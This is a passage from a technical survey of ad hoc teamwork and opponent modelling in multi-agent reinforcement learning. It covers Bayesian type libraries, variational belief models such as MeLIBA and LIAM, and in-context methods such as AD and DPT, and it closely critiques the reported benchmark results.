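where η is at most 0.5, and then rescales the weights to add up to one. The worst possible prediction now only halves a model's weight before rescaling. The price is speed. With η at 0.5, an observation shifts the odds between the 0.8 and 0.2 types by a factor of 1.5 instead of 4, so reaching 99 to 1 takes about 19 observations instead of 6.

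Polynomial weights can favour the wrong model when a teammate randomises, even if the true model is in the set, although Barrett and colleagues write that they are guaranteed to find it. Suppose a teammate goes left with probability 0.7, and the library contains this type and "always left". After ten typical moves, seven left and three right, the true type's weight shrinks to 0.088 of its starting value and that of "always left" to 0.125. After a hundred such moves, the odds favour the wrong type by about 33 to 1. This happens because the rule favours models that put high probability on the observed actions, and a model that always predicts the most common action scores best. Bayes' rule would have ruled out "always left" at the first move to the right.

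To choose its moves, PLASTIC simulates many continuations of the game. For each one, it draws a model according to the current weights and uses that model to control the simulated teammates. To measure the benefit of a correct model, Barrett and colleagues gave PLASTIC the teammates' actual rule. On a 20 by 20 grid with one kind of randomising teammate, its team caught the prey 15.1 times in 500 steps, compared with 6.1 when the ego agent followed the same rule as its teammates. With another kind, the figures were 14.5 and 2.6.

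They also calculated how well different libraries predict unfamiliar predators before the ego agent has seen them move. On their scale, 0 is no better than assuming that every move is equally likely, and 1 is exact knowledge. For 29 predators written by computer science students, four hand-written types scored 0.10. Trees learned from the other students' predators scored 0.28 for a predator left out of training. A learned library can therefore help predict an unfamiliar predator, although these predators were fairly closely related because the students were in the same class and had the same assignment and program structure.

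In simulated robot soccer, planning ahead with a model takes too much computation, so a second version, PLASTIC-Policy, stores a ready-made response to each past team. It compares changes in the players' positions with those at the most similar moments in its records, updates its belief about which past team the new one resembles, and uses the response stored for the most likely match. But it needs a separate response for every combination of teammates, while PLASTIC-Model needs only one tree per kind of teammate. *Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates* (2022) added transfer learning, which adapts old knowledge to a new case, and reported results close to or better than PLASTIC-Policy's.

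### Identifying a team without seeing its actions

PLASTIC-Model needs every agent's position and actions, but a robot with a camera often has neither. *Making Friends in the Dark* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2023) showed that Bayesian identification can work without this information. Its method, ATPO, has a complete probabilistic model of the world for each of K combinations of team and task. It uses each model to track the probability of every possible hidden state, and from these it calculates how probable the latest observation was under that model. It then gives more weight to the models that made the observation more probable.

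People had to write those models by hand as tables, which limited ATPO to small problems, the largest with 4,831 states. The 2026 version of *RecBayes* replaces the tables with a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of the past from one step to the next. During training, the ego agent works with each known team on each known task and records only its own actions and partial observations. The network learns to identify the combination of team and task from these recordings. In play, it outputs a probability for each combination after every step, and the ego agent uses these probabilities as weights to average the action probabilities of its K stored responses. RecBayes never needs the full state or the teammates' actions, even in training, but someone must label each training recording with the correct team and task.

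The tests of RecBayes used predator-prey and foraging games with up to 970,200 states, where the ego agent saw only a 5 by 5 area around itself. There were three team strategies, and the tasks differed in the direction from which each member had to approach a target. By the end of an episode, the combination of team and task that the network rated most likely was always the right one. In the larger predator-prey game, with both team and task unknown, teams with the two versions of RecBayes finished in 26 and 34 steps on average, compared with 25 when the original member played instead and 353 when a randomly acting agent did.

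RecBayes did less well when only the task was unknown. In the same game it took 79 and 59 steps, while the original team took 12. On the authors' scale, where the random agent scores 0 and the original teammate scores 1, these results score 0.85 and 0.89. Because the random agent is extremely slow, the scale makes large delays look small. In the larger foraging game, RecBayes took 34 steps against the original team's 9 and scored 0.94, which the authors consider near optimal. Slow identification explains only part of that delay, because an agent that knew the task from the start still took 22 steps.

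### Estimating what a partner can do

A type such as "chases prey A" is useless in a game without prey A. To learn things about a partner that remain useful when the task changes, *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes the partner by a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as whether it can pick things up in the kitchen. The household game TidyUP has 20 of these capabilities, which gives about a million possible partners without anyone having to write each type separately.

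The CE-CM method updates its belief about the partner's capabilities after each completed task. It randomly draws 500 possible capability lists and uses a planner to simulate how the pair would have done the task under each. It keeps the lists whose simulated events are close enough to what happened, along with those kept from earlier tasks. If more than half of the kept lists include a capability, the ego agent assumes that its partner has it and plans the next task accordingly. CE-CM needs no records of earlier partners, but it needs a simulator of the task, a known goal and a view of everything that happened. The experiments also assumed that the partner knows what both of them can do and overrides the ego agent's actions when they conflict with its own plan.

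In TidyUP, CE-CM's estimates were almost free of errors within five tasks. The share of actions that the simulated partner had to correct fell from about 75% to below 30% for a highly capable partner, and to below 5% for a less capable one. In Overcooked, a cooking game with ten capabilities, CE-CM still had about two of the ten wrong after five tasks. It assigned its partner fewer impossible jobs, but the number of corrections hardly changed for two of the three kinds of partner. Many ways of dividing up the cooking are equally good, and a partner's capabilities don't show which one it prefers.

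People were even harder to identify. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 15 participants, each playing 15 rounds of Overcooked with some of their abilities disabled. CE-CM compared each capability list with a single simulated plan, and people rarely followed that plan, so it rejected nearly every list. It got between 46% and 75% of the capabilities wrong. A second version, which simulates many plans for each list and accepts the list if any of them fits, reduced this to between 27% and 39%. For two of the three kinds of player, this was only slightly better than assuming they could do everything. Those players lacked three of the ten capabilities, so an ego agent that made that assumption would have got 30% wrong, compared with 29% and 27% for the second version.

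### When the true type is missing

Suppose the library contains only the 0.8 and 0.2 types, and the other agent goes left with probability 0.55. Each move adds about 0.14 on average to the log odds in favour of the 0.8 type, so the ego agent will typically be 99% sure of that type after 33 moves. In general, the belief settles on the type with the smallest KL divergence from the agent's true behaviour, however large that divergence is. If the agent goes left exactly half the time, the two types are equally close, and the odds wander at random until they pass 99 to 1 for one of them, which takes 16 moves on average.

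An ego agent can complete its task even if every type in its library is wrong. Albrecht and colleagues describe an agent that alternates between left and right, starting with left, and an ego agent that must match its move once. If the library contains "always right" and "left, right, right", both types are wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict the second move, so the ego agent succeeds. If the library contains only "right, left, right, left", the ego agent makes the opposite move every time and never succeeds, although it always expects to. Albrecht and colleagues proved that an ego agent with wrong types completes its task as reliably and as quickly as one that knows the true types, if the two would move between equivalent situations with the same probabilities. Designers can check this condition in advance only if they know the true types.

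During play, the ego agent needs to test the types in its library against the observations, not just against one another. Suppose it has seen 55 lefts in 100 moves. The odds in favour of the 0.8 type over the 0.2 type are then about a million to one, so it is nearly certain of the 0.8 type. But an agent that went left with probability 0.8 would produce 55 or fewer lefts less than once in a million times, so the 0.8 type is almost certainly wrong.

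Counting is harder when a type's predictions change from step to step. Albrecht and colleagues combine the whole library into one prediction by averaging the types' action probabilities, weighted by current belief. At each step, they draw imaginary actions from that prediction. They score the real and imaginary sequences, for example by how close each action's predicted probability was to that of the most likely action. They reject the prediction if the real score would be very unusual among the imaginary ones, with a p-value below 0.01. The ego agent can then try another library or switch to a cautious strategy.

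In simulations with agents whose action probabilities changed randomly at every step, most of the scores nearly always led to the right decision. A score based only on how often each action occurred did badly, because in the long run all of these agents use every action equally often. With agents that react to the ego agent, the test usually accepted correct models but often failed to reject wrong ones. Many of the wrong models differed from the true behaviour only in situations that the ego agent's play never produced. Accuracy improved considerably when the ego agent acted at random, but it remained fairly low for neural-network opponents. An ego agent that repeats the test after every move will occasionally reject a correct library, so it should wait for repeated rejections before abandoning the library.

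### What the convergence theorems assume

Kalai and Lehrer, in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), gave the best-known condition under which Bayesian predictions become correct. They studied players who repeat a game indefinitely, see every action and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Their condition, absolute continuity, is that a player assigns positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive. If it holds, the player's predictions of future play come arbitrarily close to the true probabilities.

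This condition is stricter than it sounds because it also covers events that depend on infinitely many moves. The 0.8 and 0.2 types both give any finite series of lefts and rights a positive probability. But if the agent goes left with probability 0.55, its share of lefts is certain to settle at 0.55 in the long run. Both types give that event probability zero, so the condition fails, as it should.

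Albrecht and colleagues extended the theorem to games in which the situation changes from step to step. They assume that every other agent keeps one type throughout, that the library contains this type, that the prior gives every type in the library a positive probability, and that the ego agent multiplies probabilities as described above. These assumptions guarantee absolute continuity.

The theorem doesn't specify how long convergence takes, and it covers only the course that play follows. For instance, an ego agent that always cooperates can predict an opponent perfectly without ever learning how the opponent would respond to a defection.

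Prediction is also harder when both sides are learning. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young studied games such as matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Each payoff includes a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range before play starts. Each player knows its own payoffs but not the other's, sees only the other's actions, and always plays an exact best response to its own predictions. They proved that under these assumptions the players cannot both learn to predict each other, whatever learning method they use.

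A perfectly rational player randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it, which requires the other player to show heads with one precise probability. That probability depends on payoffs the other player doesn't know, so the chance that the other player hits it exactly is zero. Both players therefore almost always have a definite next move. If each could predict the other's move, the one about to lose would switch, and the other's prediction would be wrong.

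Both theorems are correct, so in these games the beliefs of at least one player must violate absolute continuity. This result applies to two perfectly rational opponents that each try to identify the other from a library. At least one of the two libraries will lack the opponent's type, because the opponent's behaviour depends on what it has learned so far. The result does not cover an ego agent whose teammate follows a fixed rule or whose opponent sometimes makes mistakes, because Foster and Young's proof needs exact best responses on both sides.

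## Learned belief models with hidden variables

A library with only the 0.8 and 0.2 types cannot describe an agent that goes left with probability 0.55. A single adjustable number, the probability of going left, would describe that agent and any other that differs only in this probability. For a driver or a soccer player, nobody knows in advance which few numbers would summarise how the agent acts. In the late 2010s, researchers began training neural networks to find such numbers, called latent variables because they are hidden and the network must infer them from the agent's behaviour.

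### Variational autoencoders

Many of these networks are based on the variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. The encoder takes a record x, here of an agent's behaviour, and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each latent variable. These define the belief, a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over the possible values. The decoder takes a value z drawn from the belief and outputs a probability for each action in the record.

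Training should make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Calculating their exact probability would mean averaging over every possible z, which is usually too expensive, so training maximises a quantity that can never exceed its logarithm:

log p(x) ≥ E[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. q(z | x) is the encoder's belief, and p(z) is the prior, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first term is the average log probability that the decoder gives to the recorded actions, so it is high when z contains the information needed to predict them. The second term subtracts the KL divergence of the belief from the prior, which grows as the belief becomes more specific. The bound is lower than log p(x) by exactly the KL divergence between the encoder's belief and the one that Bayes' rule would give. For a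 fixed decoder, raising the bound therefore moves the encoder's belief closer to the Bayesian one.

For a single latent variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the KL term is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). Suppose that half of all agents go left with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The decoder's average log probability per action is −0.69 if it cannot tell the two kinds apart and −0.50 if it can, a gain of 0.19. If the encoder gives one kind a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the KL term is 3.8, which takes about 20 actions to offset. Means of 1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 still separate the two kinds nearly every time, and the KL term is then only 0.82, which takes about five actions to offset. Training therefore favours beliefs that are no more precise than the predictions require.

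Networks learn by small adjustments in the direction that improves the score, and a random draw inside the network would normally make that direction hard to compute. Kingma and Welling therefore draw random noise ε separately and calculate z = μ + σε, so that the effect of changing μ or σ is easy to compute. Nobody has to label the agents in the training records or decide how many kinds there are.

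### Planning with a belief

Once the ego agent has a belief, it still has to choose an action. In interactive Bayesian reinforcement learning, it plans for how its belief will change, as in the formula of Albrecht and colleagues. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier worked on this problem in 2003. Hoang and Low (2013), in *A General Framework for Interacting Bayes-Optimally with Self-Interested Agents*, write the value of being in state s with belief b as:

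V(s, b) = max_u Σ_v P(v | s, b) · [ r(s, u, v) + φ · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, u, v) · V(s′, b_v) ]

Here u is the ego agent's action, v is the other agent's action, r is the immediate payoff and φ is a discount factor below 1 for later payoffs. P(v | s, b) is the probability of v averaged over the belief b, and b_v is the belief after updating on v with Bayes' rule. Because V(s′, b_v) depends on the updated belief, the value of an action includes the benefit of any useful information it leads to. A policy that achieves this value is Bayes-optimal. It gives up immediate payoff to learn about the other agent only when the expected gain in later payoff is larger.

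An exact solution requires comparing plans that specify a response to everything the other agent might do. With one state and two actions for each player, there are 2 such plans for one round, 8 for two rounds, 128 for three and more than two billion for five. Hoang and Low reduced the work by keeping only the plans that were best for at least one belief in a sample.

They also objected to the usual prior, which treats the other agent's behaviour in each state as a separate unknown. A few parameters can describe how a driver behaves in many situations, so what the ego agent sees in one state can improve its predictions in another. In their framework, an expert has to supply those parameters.

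### MeLIBA

*Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) uses neural networks for both the belief and the planning. In its method, MeLIBA (Meta Learning Interactive Bayesian Agents), a variational autoencoder forms the belief, and a policy network learns by trial and error which actions work well under which beliefs. The two networks are meta-trained together over many games with partners drawn at random from one collection. The aim is for them to learn both how to infer quickly what a partner is like and how to respond.

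MeLIBA describes each of the other agents with two latent variables. The permanent variable m represents the agent's character, which stays the same throughout the game. The temporary variable m_t represents its mental state at step t, such as a count of how often others have cooperated. This division suits agents that follow a fixed rule but react to history, such as tit-for-tat. Rabinowitz and colleagues proposed it in 2018 for a network that only observed other agents.

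The encoder is a recurrent network that reads all states, actions and payoffs so far. After each step, the decoder predicts everything the other agents will do in the rest of the game, and training compares this with what they did in the recorded games. At step t, training maximises:

E[ log p(future actions | s_t, m, m_t) ] − KL( q(m, m_t | H_t) ‖ q(m, m_t | H_{t−1}) )

H_t is the history up to step t. The prior in the KL term is the belief from the previous step, as in Bayes' rule, where each new belief becomes the prior for the next observation. Before the first step, the prior is again a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

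With this choice of prior, correcting a confident mistake incurs a large penalty. Moving from the initial belief to a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 3.8 to the KL term, but then moving to a mean of −2 with the same standard deviation adds 800. Zintgraf and colleagues multiplied the KL term by 0.05 in their experiments, which still leaves a penalty of 40. Training therefore pushes the encoder to stay uncertain until the evidence is good and then to keep its estimate. This is sensible if character never changes, as MeLIBA assumes.

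The policy receives the current state and the means and variances of the belief. *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2020) describes an earlier method, which Zintgraf and colleagues call LIOM, that gives the policy only a random sample from the belief. At the start of a game, when the belief is still uncertain, the sample might be 1.8, but a confident belief centred on 1.8 could just as easily produce that value. A policy given only the sample can't distinguish these cases, so it can't determine whether finding out more is worthwhile. With the variance as an input, it can learn to explore while the variance is large.

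### Chicken and Treasure Hunt

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. Both get 1 point if both swerve, and both lose 1 point if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets nothing and the other gets 8 points. Zintgraf and colleagues had MeLIBA play 13 rounds against one of three versions of tit-for-tat, which swerve only if MeLIBA has swerved in the last one, two or three rounds, depending on the version.

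The Bayes-optimal plan is to swerve until the opponent does too, which reveals its type. After that, the ego agent swerves just often enough to make the opponent swerve next, then goes straight and scores 8 points. It can do this every second, third or fourth round, depending on the opponent, for an average of 4, 2.7 or 2 points a round, compared with 1 point each for two drivers who always swerve.

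MeLIBA learned this plan. The permanent variable separated the three opponents after one or two steps, about as early as their behaviour differed. The temporary variable counted swerves. A version without the temporary variable did worse because its simpler decoder could not represent an opponent that reacts to earlier rounds. LIOM, which has the same limitation and also gives its policy only a sample, did much worse still. Giving LIOM more latent variables helped somewhat but did not solve the problem.

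However, RL², a recurrent policy trained only on payoffs, also learned the plan quickly without predicting anyone's actions. Since none of the three opponents ever randomises, Bayes' rule with a library of all three would have identified them just as fast. The experiment shows that a network can learn the types on its own with enough training, which for MeLIBA was 10 million rounds, or about 770,000 games.

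Treasure Hunt is a cooperative game in which two agents collect coloured coins on a 10 by 10 grid and take them to the bank of the same colour. The team does best if the ego agent works out which colour its partner prefers and collects the others. Two of the hand-written partners each preferred one colour, and a third alternated between colours. Over games of 100 steps, the three models that predict the partner's actions (MeLIBA, MeLIBA without the temporary variable, and LIOM) averaged returns of 10.0 to 10.2. RL² averaged 7.7, and a policy that could not adapt averaged 1.3. Each average comes from three training runs, but the gaps between roughly 10, 7.7 and 1.3 are much larger than the reported uncertainty.

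Zintgraf and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the partner from each network's internal state. The classifier was accurate when given MeLIBA's latent variables and less accurate when given RL²'s state. They suggest that RL² may not have learned to use the information it had about its partner. At one point they write that RL² failed to outperform the non-adaptive policy, but in their own results RL² scored 7.7, far above the non-adaptive policy's 1.3.

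Predicting actions helped in Treasure Hunt but was unnecessary in Chicken. The temporary variable and the full belief helped in Chicken but made no difference in Treasure Hunt. Even for the partner that alternated colours, remembering its type and the last coin it had collected was enough.

In both games, Zintgraf and colleagues tested MeLIBA only with partners it had trained with, and no partner's character changed during a game. They reset every partner's memory between games, so no partner could learn from one game to the next. The results therefore show how quickly MeLIBA recognises a partner from its training distribution, but not how similar a new partner must be to the training partners for MeLIBA to recognise it.

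### Learning from the ego agent's own observations

MeLIBA requires the full state of the game and everyone's actions, whereas LIOM's encoder uses only the ego agent's own observations, actions and payoffs. During training, LIOM's decoder learns to predict the other agents' observations and actions. The ego agent doesn't need the decoder after training.

Papoudakis and Albrecht did test with unfamiliar opponents. In each of four small simulated games, they trained with five opponents and tested with those five and five others. They also tested a second method, whose encoder could read the opponents' own observations and actions during play. It earned more reward than LIOM against the familiar opponents in all four games but did poorly against the unfamiliar ones in two games, apparently because it had overfitted to the training opponents. The two methods also used different reinforcement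 learning algorithms, which may explain part of the difference. The method whose latent variables revealed most about the opponent's identity did not always earn the most reward.

A few months later, *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) introduced a simpler method, LIAM (Local Information Agent Modelling), which has since become a standard baseline. After each step, LIAM's decoder reconstructs the other agent's current observation and action. The encoder outputs a single vector with no variance, so LIAM is not a variational autoencoder. Papoudakis and colleagues tried a variational version in one game, but it received less reward, and they believe the KL term was too restrictive.

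In that game, double speaker-listener, two agents must each reach the landmark of their own colour, but each sees only the other's colour, so they have to exchange messages. The partner came from a set of ten, some of which used different messages for the same colours. After ten steps, LIAM used the ego agent's own observations to identify both the ego agent's colour and its partner's action more than 90% of the time. In one episode, the ego agent was red but had concluded by step 7 that it was blue and set off for the wrong landmark. It then watched how its partner reacted to several messages and corrected its mistake.

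Papoudakis and colleagues also trained a network to identify which of the ten policies the partner was following, as a type library would. This method earned almost as much reward as LIAM in this game, but much less when they combined the partners' ways of speaking and moving into 100 policies. The ego agent needs to know what a message means, and many different partners can mean the same thing by it, so a latent variable for meaning is more useful than a separate label for each of the 100 policies.

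For its main results, LIAM was tested with the same ten policies per game that it trained with. It can only learn an average over the possible partners unless the other agent's actions affect what the ego agent observes. Training took 10 million to 40 million steps.

### Inferring the team's situation

*Online Ad Hoc Teamwork under Partial Observability* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) presents ODITS, a method that predicts the team's future payoff instead of the teammates' actions. During training, one encoder compresses the full state and the teammates' actions into a latent variable for the "teamwork situation". A second encoder produces a substitute for that variable from the ego agent's latest observations, action and payoff, which are all the agent will have during play. Part of the training loss makes the substitute carry the same information as the original.

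The ego agent uses the substitute to estimate how much each of its actions would contribute to the team. Another network combines that estimate with the original variable to predict the team's total future payoff, and the prediction errors train the system. During play, the agent uses only the second encoder and the estimates for its own actions. In a pursuit game, a single latent number was enough to describe the situation.

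A coin-collecting game illustrates how this differs from identifying a type. Suppose the ego agent has trained with a teammate that collects green coins and then blue ones, and now meets one that collects green and then red. If the agent picks the closest known type, it sees the teammate going for green, infers the familiar type and collects blue coins, and the team loses 200 points for each one. According to Gu and colleagues, ODITS instead learns to collect whatever colour its teammate is currently collecting. The new teammate need not match any earlier one over a whole game, as long as each stage of its behaviour is familiar.

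Gu and colleagues tested this with teammates that ODITS had not been trained with. For each task, they used five learning algorithms to produce 60 teammate policies, picked 15 that behaved differently from one another, and randomly assigned eight to training and seven to testing. In pursuit games with two, four or eight predators, teams with ODITS caught more prey than teams with any of three type-based methods, including PLASTIC and the switch detector of Ravula and colleagues. ODITS also did best in a task where agents construct buildings and stop them from burning down.

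The type-based methods were at a disadvantage because they were designed for a full view of the game but received only the ego agent's limited view. In the building task, they even did worse than a single policy that did not distinguish between teammates. One agent can complete a building alone, so adapting to teammates matters less there. The seven test policies were new, but they came from the same algorithms as the eight training policies. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how the variety of training teammates affects the results.

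### What became of these methods

In 2025 and 2026, researchers used these methods mainly as baselines and starting points. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* compares its system with LIAM, and *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) compares its own with ODITS. Other papers relax the original assumptions. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) adapts LIAM to teams in which every agent is learning. *NestRL* (2026) includes a version of LIAM that keeps its memory across five games with the same partner instead of resetting it after each game.

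Newer systems also reuse parts of MeLIBA. *Dreaming Of Others* (2026) adds a latent variable for the teammate to a world model, a network that simulates how a game might continue. Its loss includes a KL term that keeps each belief close to the one predicted from the previous step. The ego agent can practise with imagined partners by sampling different values of the variable. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) follows Zintgraf and colleagues in predicting several future actions, but then groups the latent values into clusters, which brings back a finite list of types.

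LIAM took only short lists of numbers as observations. Papoudakis and colleagues expected camera images to cause trouble, because reconstructing every pixel wastes effort on irrelevant detail. *Before We Act* (2026) describes a system for teams of robots that forms its belief from camera images and the robot's own movements and instructions. The system uses this belief to estimate how the team would respond to each of several possible actions, such as waiting or retreating. As in LIAM, information about the rest of the team is available only during training.

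A separate prediction task may not be necessary. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) trained recurrent agents for the cooking game Overcooked using only their own observations and the payoff. Agents that had trained with partners of varied ability averaged 9.43 soups per game with new partners. Recurrent agents that had trained with a single partner averaged 5.8, and agents without memory averaged 1.08. Memory and varied partners can therefore be enough for an agent to adapt, although these figures do not show whether predicting the partner's actions would have helped further.

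If a system does make predictions, its designer has to choose what it should predict. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single target suits every game. Only the opponent's next action matters in rock-paper-scissors, but a chess player also has to think about later positions. The paper's system, MIX, trains four encoders to predict the opponent's actions, the opponent's observations, future states and the agent's own future payoffs. The policy learns how much weight to give each encoder. MIX matched or beat earlier methods in foraging, pursuit, Kuhn poker and simulated football.

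*JaxAHT* (2026) tested MeLIBA and LIAM with teammates they had not trained with, which the original experiments mostly did not do. These teammates included hand-written rules, trained policies and, in some games, models based on human play. Each algorithm was given a controlled computing budget and had its settings tuned separately. No algorithm was consistently best across foraging, Overcooked and the card game Hanabi, and modelling the teammate helped mainly in tasks where teammates take on distinct roles. Treasure Hunt fits that pattern, because a partner that collects only one colour leaves the ego agent a clear job.

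## Sequence models and language models that infer a partner from its record

RL² and the recurrent Overcooked agents adapted to their partners without a separate prediction task. Designers can also train such an agent on recorded games with many different partners, using one network that maps the history so far to the ego agent's next action. Any model of the partner exists only implicitly, in the network's internal calculations.

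In in-context reinforcement learning, an agent plays better as its history grows, without any change to its weights. Its network is usually a transformer, the kind of sequence model that underlies language models. The network can draw on anything in its context window, which is the recent history it takes as input. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) points out that such an agent has no opponent model to refit during play. However, how well it can model opponents depends largely on the length of its context, and a longer context needs a larger network and more training.

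### Copying a learner or copying an expert

Algorithm Distillation (AD), which Laskin and colleagues published in 2023, trains the network to imitate learning. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns from scratch with one partner, and the designer records its games from random to competent play. The designer repeats this with many partners, then trains the network to predict the agent's next action from the preceding stretch of its record. When a stretch covers several games, the agent tends to play better in the later ones, so the network has to predict some improvement to be accurate. With a new partner, the network should therefore start badly and get better, as the agent did.

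The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which Lee and colleagues published in the same year, imitates the fully trained expert instead. The designer labels each recorded situation with the action a* that the expert would choose. The network learns to predict a* from the current observation o and an unordered set C of past steps with the same partner.

Training minimises the average of −log π(a* | o, C). The network with the lowest possible average outputs the true probability of each expert action given o and C. Because the expert's action depends on which partner θ produced the record, that probability is:

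π(a | o, C) = Σ P(θ | C) · P(a* = a | o, θ)

The sum is over the training partners. P(θ | C) is the Bayesian posterior with the mix of training partners as the prior, so a network that predicts the expert well has to approximate Bayesian inference.

Suppose the ego agent has to match its partner's move, and half of the training partners go left with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. The expert always goes left with the 0.8 partners and right with the 0.2 partners. When the record is a single move to the left, 80% of such records come from 0.8 partners, so a well-trained network goes left with probability 0.8. After three moves to the left, the odds that the partner is a 0.8 partner are 64 to 1, and the network goes left with probability 0.98. AD also outputs conditional probabilities, but they predict what a half-trained learner would do next, which may be far from the best response.

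Sampling an action from DPT's output is equivalent to sampling one partner from the belief and responding to that partner, which is called posterior sampling. Albrecht and colleagues instead average over types. The expert never chooses an action that is second best against every partner, so DPT won't choose it either, even when it is the safest option. The expert also already knows its partner and never makes a move just to find out more, so DPT has no such moves to copy, whereas AD can copy the learner's exploration.

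DPT shares the main weakness of a type library, since even an ideal network assigns all probability to the training partners. A real network may not match this ideal when the partner is unfamiliar, because its training included no such records.

### TAO

Jing, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-Context Learning*, applied similar training to opponents, using only recorded games against a fixed set of them. Their system, TAO (Transformer Against Opponent), first trains an encoder that compresses an opponent's games into vectors. One part of the loss trains the vectors from one game to help predict the same opponent's actions in another. A second part pulls together vectors from the same opponent and pushes apart those from different opponents. A decoder then learns to predict a near-best action from these vectors and the ego agent's own game. During play,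 TAO feeds the encoder excerpts from the opponent's most recent games, with all weights frozen.

Jing and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, TAO is equivalent to posterior sampling and eventually recognises any opponent from its training set. The proof does not cover new opponents, but they report that TAO adapted faster than earlier methods in a simple soccer game and a game with moving particles, particularly to opponents it had not seen. TAO needs the opponent's own observations, actions and payoffs, which many ego agents cannot see. A follow-up, *Opponent Modeling with In-Context Search* (2024), adds a search through possible continuations before each move.

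### A large test with unfamiliar teammates

Two years later, some of the same researchers tested whether AD and DPT could adapt to new teammates. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) built the ICRL4AHT benchmark on OvercookedV2. In this version of the cooking game, each of the two cooks sees only the 5 by 5 area around itself. The team gains 20 points for a correct dish and loses 20 for a wrong one, and the recipe can change after every delivery.

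For each kitchen, Jing and colleagues used four reinforcement learning algorithms to produce 80 training partners and kept only partners that played reasonably well. A new ego agent then learned from scratch with each partner for 60 million steps, in 1,024 copies of the kitchen at once. The researchers kept the 128 recordings per partner with the best combination of final score and improvement, which left about 150 million transitions (single recorded steps) per kitchen.

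The test partners were scripted and came from four families, and each kept the same rule throughout. "Recipe-aware" partners contribute least without help, and "territory" partners mostly stay in their own part of the kitchen, where some idle or block the way. "Assembly line" partners usually handle one stage of the work, and "utility-greedy" partners do whichever job looks most valuable and can complete orders alone. On average, the scripted partners chose a different action from the training partners in more than half of the situations that came up.

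Each method played 100 games with each test partner. These are the average returns over the six kitchens that the methods had trained in:

| Test partner | AD | DPT | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe-aware | −3.5 | −3.7 | −1.0 |
| Territory | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Assembly line | 8.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Utility-greedy | 27.4 | 27.0 | 25.6 |
| All partners | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

A third method, AMAGO-Offline, learned from the same data but aimed directly at high returns instead of imitating actions. It averaged 8.3. (The paper's text gives different averages for AD, DPT and random play, but they do not match its tables.)

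None of the methods improved much as they played more games with a partner. Returns stayed nearly flat, and on average were hardly higher in the last 20 games than in the first 20. Longer contexts made little difference. In the hardest kitchen, "test wide", AD scored −7.9 with a context of 500 transitions and −8.8 with 2,000, while DPT improved from −15.9 to −8.7. Both did worse than random play, which scored 0. Contexts of up to 10,000 transitions brought only modest further gains.

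Jing and colleagues also tried larger networks, a recurrent network in place of the transformer, and extra prediction tasks, none of which changed the overall result. Giving AD its partner's actions as an additional input raised its average from 8.1 to 9.0. Missing information about the partner's actions was evidently not the methods' only problem.

### How much the benchmark shows

The pooled averages are weak evidence of adaptation, because most of the points came from partners that could do the whole job themselves. In four of the six kitchens, AD and DPT both scored exactly 40, or two correct dishes per game, with every utility-greedy partner. Random play scored between 35 and 40 with the same partners, so the ego agent only had to avoid obstructing them. The learners that produced the training data also finished at about 40 on average, which suggests little was left to gain.

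With recipe-aware and territory partners, AD and DPT scored exactly 0 in those four kitchens. There may have been plenty of room to improve with these partners, but the training records probably didn't show how. Every training partner was competent, so the ego agent had little chance to learn how to run a kitchen with a partner that idles or blocks, and recognising such a partner is of little use without a good response to it. Jing and colleagues compared the methods with random play but not with an agent trained on each scripted partner, so their results don't show how much identifying the partner perfectly would have raised the scores.

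In the two remaining kitchens, the methods' results differed clearly from one another and from random play. In "demo wide", AD averaged 5.5 and DPT 9.1, compared with 0.2 for random play. In "test wide", both did much worse than random play. DPT's return there with recipe-aware partners was −23.4, an average loss per game greater than the penalty for one wrong dish. With new partners in familiar kitchens, the methods' averages were below random play in only one of six kitchens, although Jing and colleagues write that the methods often underperform it.

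When the kitchen was also new, random play did better relative to the trained agents, averaging 8.0 compared with 6.9 for DPT, 3.4 for AMAGO-Offline and 2.6 for AD. One of the two new kitchens was a cramped room with the pot and the serving hatch swapped. With utility-greedy partners, random play scored 17.9 there, AD 3.3 and DPT 2.3, so the trained agents must have obstructed partners that needed no help. AD and DPT had trained for this test in a single kitchen with the original arrangement, so their training did not require them to adjust to a new one.

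The gap between training and test partners can't fully explain the flat curves. Jing and colleagues also tested AD and DPT with new partners from the same learning algorithms as the training partners. Returns were moderately higher but still improved little from game to game.

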